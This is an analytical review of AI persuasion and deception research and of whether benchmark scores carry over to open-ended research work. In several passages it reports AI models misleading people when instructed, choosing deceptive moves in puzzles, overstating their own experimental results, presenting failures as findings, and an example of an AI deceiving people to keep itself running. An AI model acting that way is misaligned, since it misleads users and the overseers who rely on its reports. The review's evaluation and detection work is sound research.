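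On the first quiz question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but this lead fell by about a point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers, which suggests that people learned to distrust it. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders, though it was better at misleading people. The humans were fairly weak competition, since they wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

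Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) chose much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, recruited elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. People who talked to a persuader did not know whether it was a human or an AI.

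| Persuader | Effect on political attitudes (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average across models | about 13 |

Coached debaters could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points, in an experiment where the AI did slightly better than its overall average. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

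The researchers also tested whether AI could get people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still more persuasive, but only by 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

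Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. The 2026 experiments are strong evidence that AI can be more persuasive than even skilled people in text conversations with strangers. They don't show how it would compare with a friend, a doctor or a salesperson speaking face to face.

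### What makes a model persuasive

In the 2026 experiments, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI was apparently more persuasive because it could supply more information. The rule against pasting in prepared text may have added to this advantage.

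Larger experiments had already pointed to the same explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. The study, later published in *Science*, compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
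| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies that a second model predicts will persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

The figure for computing power is an average across all the models. Among commercial models, which differ in their later training, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

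For the third method in the table, the researchers trained a model on earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restrictions on the largest commercial models would therefore not stop a determined group from building a persuasive system.

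Instructions to use facts and evidence raised the average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 under a basic prompt, and worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's values. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion.

When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. It was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the August 2024 version.

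False claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. Telling one large Llama model to use fabricated information increased its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not make it significantly more persuasive. The falsehoods were more likely a by-product of making so many claims. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

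### Telling a lie from a mistake

Fact-checking can show that a model's claim is false, but calling the claim deception also requires evidence that the model had the correct information and that the falsehood served an aim. One way to get this evidence is to ask the model the same question while giving it different aims.

Suppose a model has a document saying that a sleeping pill leaves 20 percent of users drowsy in the morning. The evaluator asks for the figure first in a neutral setting, then while the model is selling the pill, and then while it is selling a rival product. The answers below are invented.

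| Setting | Mistaken model | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 12% | 20% |
| Selling the pill | 12% | 8% |
| Selling a rival product | 12% | 35% |

The mistaken model misreads the document the same way every time, while the deceptive model gives the right figure when the sale doesn't depend on it and otherwise makes whichever error helps the sale. Because answers vary by chance, the evaluator would have to repeat each question many times.

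Some cases would remain unclear, since a model may exaggerate because it is imitating how salespeople write, without planning to mislead. Finding such a plan in the chain of thought would be strong evidence of deception, but not finding one proves little, because models often omit from it things that influenced their answers.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts, but the instruction also raised its output from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. It may have run out of accurate claims to make. Checking its claims against the web cannot show whether this happened, but asking it about the same claims in a neutral setting could.

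The quiz experiment avoids much of this difficulty because the researchers told Claude when to argue for the wrong answer. The experiment is a good test of whether a model can mislead people, but it doesn't test whether the model would choose to. The AI in Hinton's example, which deceives people to stay in existence, would need both the ability and the inclination.

Early tests of deception used no human subjects. In 2024 Thilo Hagendorff published experiments that gave models short text puzzles in which misleading another character would help achieve a stated goal. GPT-4 chose the misleading option about 99 percent of the time in the simple puzzles, while earlier models showed no such ability. The results showed that GPT-4 could work out which statement would create a false belief, but they did not show whether it could deceive a real person.

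Newer benchmarks cover more situations. Akbulut and colleagues describe several, including DeceptionBench, which examines models' written reasoning in areas such as health care, and OpenDeception, which simulates conversations between AI agents. Akbulut and colleagues argue that simulated users are a poor substitute for people. Their results support this, because Gemini used manipulative cues more often in simulated conversations than in real ones.

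### Whether newer models persuade or deceive better

The cleanest comparison over time is between two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in the same 2025 experiment. The August 2024 version had an effect of 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version had an effect of 11.8. But GPT-4.5, a newer and probably much larger model than the original GPT-4o, had an effect of only 10.5 points. An earlier study by Esin Durmus and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last.

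Progress since early 2025 looks modest. The March 2025 GPT-4o had an average effect of 11.8 points in the earlier study. In the 2026 study, the AI's average effect was 13.9 points in the first two experiments, which began in October 2025, and about 12.8 points in the third, held around April 2026. These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different issues. They probably also exaggerate the improvement, because the AI in the 2026 study always had instructions to use facts and evidence, while the 11.8 points is an average over several kinds of prompt.

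Persuasion scores cannot keep doubling as time horizons do, because attitudes are rated on a scale that stops at 100. People may also have psychological limits on how far a single conversation can move them. In 2025 the researchers estimated that combining the best model, prompt and training would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, not far above what the later experiments found.

There is even less evidence of a trend in deception. None of these experiments gave a series of models the same deception test with human subjects. Hagendorff's simple puzzles can't measure later progress, because GPT-4 had already saturated them.

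Forecasts also can't show whether persuasion is advancing faster than expected. The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' persuasion risk rating from "medium" to "high". The median forecast was a 40 percent chance, according to Epoch AI, but the question never resolved because OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025. OpenAI did raise its ratings in the other three risk areas the survey covered, but those ratings don't measure persuasion.

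In July 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that AI could become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders. The experiments that began that October confirmed this for text conversations, but the prediction can't be scored because it had no date or probability.

### Evidence from real campaigns

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how the operators hid behind a fake research center and fake journalists.

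The Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the campaign's research center employed local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the center published was these employees' own research rather than AI-generated text, but the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors.

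The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these appeared to draw little attention. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established news outlets reached more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts. Some of the Russian operators' claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

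These campaigns did not closely resemble the laboratory experiments, where paid volunteers talked to a persuasive AI for a median of 14 minutes. The campaigns mostly used AI to produce documents and comments, and their success depended on getting other people to publish that material. Reach can matter more than persuasive skill. For example, if 1,000 people each have a conversation that moves them 13 points, the total shift is 13,000 points, while an article that moves 100,000 readers by one point each has nearly eight times that effect.

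OpenAI's findings concern reach, and a widely read story may not change anyone's mind. A real campaign also has no control group to show what people would have believed without it. Some claims of success come from the operators' reports to their superiors, which they had reason to exaggerate.

OpenAI reported other campaigns in 2026, including two groups of accounts in June, probably from China, that targeted American debates about AI, and a Russian campaign in August that promoted a self-described expert community. OpenAI can only report the campaigns it detects, and operators who run an open model on their own computers would not appear in its reports.

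Some campaigns may already work more like the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A campaign could measure the effect on actual voters by contacting a random half of its list and surveying both halves afterwards.

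## Checking whether test scores carry over to open-ended work

Laboratory persuasion scores are a poor guide to what an influence campaign will achieve. Scores in mathematics and software could mislead in a similar way, because they come from tasks with results a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Much real work is open-ended, and a program can't check, for example, whether a research question was worth asking.

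### Why tests and training favor the same tasks

Benchmarks use verifiable tasks partly because expert grading takes so long. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks, so testing one model at six runs per task takes nearly 1,400 runs. A program can grade those quickly, but an expert spending two hours on each run would need more than 2,700 hours to grade a single model.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 selected tests and demonstrations of AI doing AI research. Eleven use automatic scoring and three rely on human reviewers.

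Human reviewers also disagree with one another. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS ran experiments in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. With scores this inconsistent, it takes many graded papers to show that one model is slightly better than another.

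Reinforcement learning also depends on tasks that are easy to mark, so developers train models most on the kinds of task that are easiest to test. Benchmark scores can then rise faster than ability at other work, even if nobody cheats and no test questions leak. Some of the training presumably carries over, since double-checking is useful in almost any task, but measuring how much requires testing models directly on that other work.

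### A gap in level and a difference in growth

A model can be worse at open-ended work than at verifiable tasks and still improve equally fast at both. In this invented example, the time horizon on verifiable tasks grows tenfold a year.

| Year | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks, same growth | Open-ended tasks, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 10 hours | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
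| 2 | 100 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 8 minutes |

In the third column, the horizon on open-ended work is always one thirtieth as long as on verifiable tasks, which puts open-ended work about 18 months behind. The difference still grows from 58 minutes to nearly 97 hours. In the last column, the ratio grows from 30 to 750, and the delay gets longer every year. Either case could accurately be called a growing gap, but benchmarks overstate the rate of progress only in the second.

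### METR's judgment tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization. METR also gave models tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

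Newsroom America adds that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but a design may clear METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to want to use. A pass-or-fail standard can also hide improvement, because designs can go from hopeless to nearly useful and still fail.

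The change in ratings is evidence that models have improved at a task that is hard to check. It doesn't show how fast they improved, since nobody knows how many doublings lie between "clearly below" and "borderline above". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Open-ended tests are still a small part of METR's evidence. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 included a test of conceptual argument and Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. But METR (2026) based that assessment mainly on what it knew of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

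### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. The original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote. One paper was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data.

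The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, separate credits for experiments, and web access. The answers could not have been in the training data, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
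| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering without help, searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled the original authors' own. But they misjudged what the experiments meant, abandoning good hypotheses after small, weak tests and then presenting the failures as substantive findings.

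Kirgis and colleagues report that the agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, although AI reviewers were still rejecting their drafts. When a reviewer criticized the basic design, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample. Still, repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the result probably does not depend on one model or set of tools.

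Before seeing any results, twelve of this study's collaborators gave a median probability of 30 percent that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance, and 60 percent that they would produce some minor findings of interest to the original authors. The agents produced such findings but did not earn even a weak acceptance. The Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so neither outcome was a big surprise to the collaborators.

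If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use them to check work in reinforcement learning, which would make open-ended research much more like a verifiable task. In the experiment, the AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The models are also weak at scoring philosophical arguments, which is another reason to doubt that they can judge research reliably.

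### Epoch AI's tests of invention and staff work

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI set a narrower research problem, asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain over ordinary training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. If ordinary training scored 40 and the human method scored 60, for example, the models' methods would score 43 and 40.4. The models overstated these results in their write-ups.

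The gain was a measured number, so subjective grading can't explain this failure. The models had to find an idea, and a checker is little help to a model that never tries the right one. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models had become better at inventing methods.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

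Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two models are roughly tied on Epoch AI's capability index. Models with similar benchmark results may therefore not be equally useful to a particular employer. Hand grading of one organization's tasks can't establish which model is better in general.

Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That is a reason not to use them to check open-ended research, because training would then reward the faults they miss.

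### Internal time horizons at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe a much larger sample of real work because their employees give agents tasks all day. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal it set the previous fall of having an automated "research intern" by that month. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

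OpenAI had set a date for this prediction and says it came true on time. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged the result, and "well-defined" excludes much of what made the agents fail in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. The Rundown AI points out that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and that OpenAI's success charts left out uncertain outcomes. For example, if 50 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 62.5 percent, when the true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent.

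OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on November 18. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of its figures. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Code is usually easier to check than a research plan, so something besides ease of checking evidently affects how well agents do.

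Naam compares projected and internal time horizons at 80 percent success, using the OpenAI report and a document on Google's Gemini 4. He takes the projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index. His published ratios imply the following horizon lengths, if he used the same internal figures throughout.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal horizon | about 12 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| Projected for the same company's models | about 6.6 hours (33 times as long) | about 6.2 hours (41 times as long) |
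| Projected for the best model on September 1 | 26.7 hours (133 times as long) | 26.7 hours (177 times as long) |

The bottom row is a poor comparison because it sets one company's agents against the best model from any developer. Its projection also looks too high. In November, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50 percent success, and the horizon at 80 percent must be shorter. The ratios of 133 and 177 therefore partly reflect a projection that exceeded METR's measurements.

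The ratios of 33 and 41 are stronger evidence, though the quantities still differ. Employees' requests, unlike METR's tasks, may depend on unstated context. METR's times also come from people new to the code, so if OpenAI's are for staff who know it, the same job would count as shorter in OpenAI's data.

The 80 percent standard can widen the gap further if some real tasks are impossible, an objection that Naam answers in an addendum. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours on feasible tasks, with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example. Its 80 percent horizon is then about 2 hours. If 15 percent of the tasks at every length are impossible, the same agent has to pass 94 percent of the feasible ones to reach 80 percent overall. Its measured 80 percent horizon drops by a factor of five, to 24 minutes, while its 50 percent horizon drops by only a third, to 6.6 hours.

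OpenAI's agents come closer to the benchmarks at the lower standard, but the difference is still large. They completed 46 percent of tasks that last two to four hours, which suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly two hours, about one thirteenth of METR's 27 hours. The systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered plausible would explain only a 2.3-fold difference.

However, a gap this large in the level of performance should not have been a surprise. METR's 2025 comparison of fields had already found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models were bad at reading screens. If internal horizons also double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 18 months.

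### Whether the gap is growing

Naam argues that internal horizons are growing more slowly. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew far less between June and October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. If he is right, the delay is getting longer, and benchmarks are a bad guide to how fast AI is improving at real work, as well as to how well it does that work.

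Four months is a short period for such a test. At METR's recent rate, the horizon should have slightly more than doubled, and a change in the tasks could easily hide that much growth. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks of the same length became harder between June and October, the measured horizon would grow more slowly than the agents' ability.

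In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the broader claim that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think that people and institutions will largely determine how fast its effects arrive. All three also worked on the experiment with unpublished papers, which is some of the best evidence that the chasm exists. That experiment tested models from a single summer, so it can't show that the chasm is growing. The same is true of Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks.

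Evidence of progress on open-ended work includes METR's ratings of evaluation designs and OpenAI's statement that its agents are succeeding more often at complex work. Bots also caught up with professional forecasters between 2025 and 2026. Forecasting falls somewhere between test questions and open-ended work, because it requires judgment but has clear answers, which arrive weeks or months later.

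All of these checks show a large gap between test scores and performance on open-ended work. It is plausible that the two are also improving at different rates, because developers can train much more intensively on verifiable tasks, but the evidence for this is a few months of internal data from one company. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled covers well-specified tasks, so it is uncertain whether the estimate also holds for open-ended work.

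AI could speed up a whole job considerably even if it got no better at open-ended work. Suppose a researcher spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week on verifiable work and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The week's work then takes 18.4 hours, so the researcher gets about 2.2 times as much done. Even if the verifiable part took no time, this would rise only to 2.5. OpenAI similarly warns that bottlenecks will probably keep overall research progress from rising as fast as its own figures for code output or the number of experiments.

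Epoch AI has proposed dividing the whole job of AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Repeating the ratings could show whether the open-ended tasks are falling further behind, although the ratings are judgments. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on a larger set of papers. To measure growth, they would have to give several generations of models the same unpublished questions and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which model produced them.
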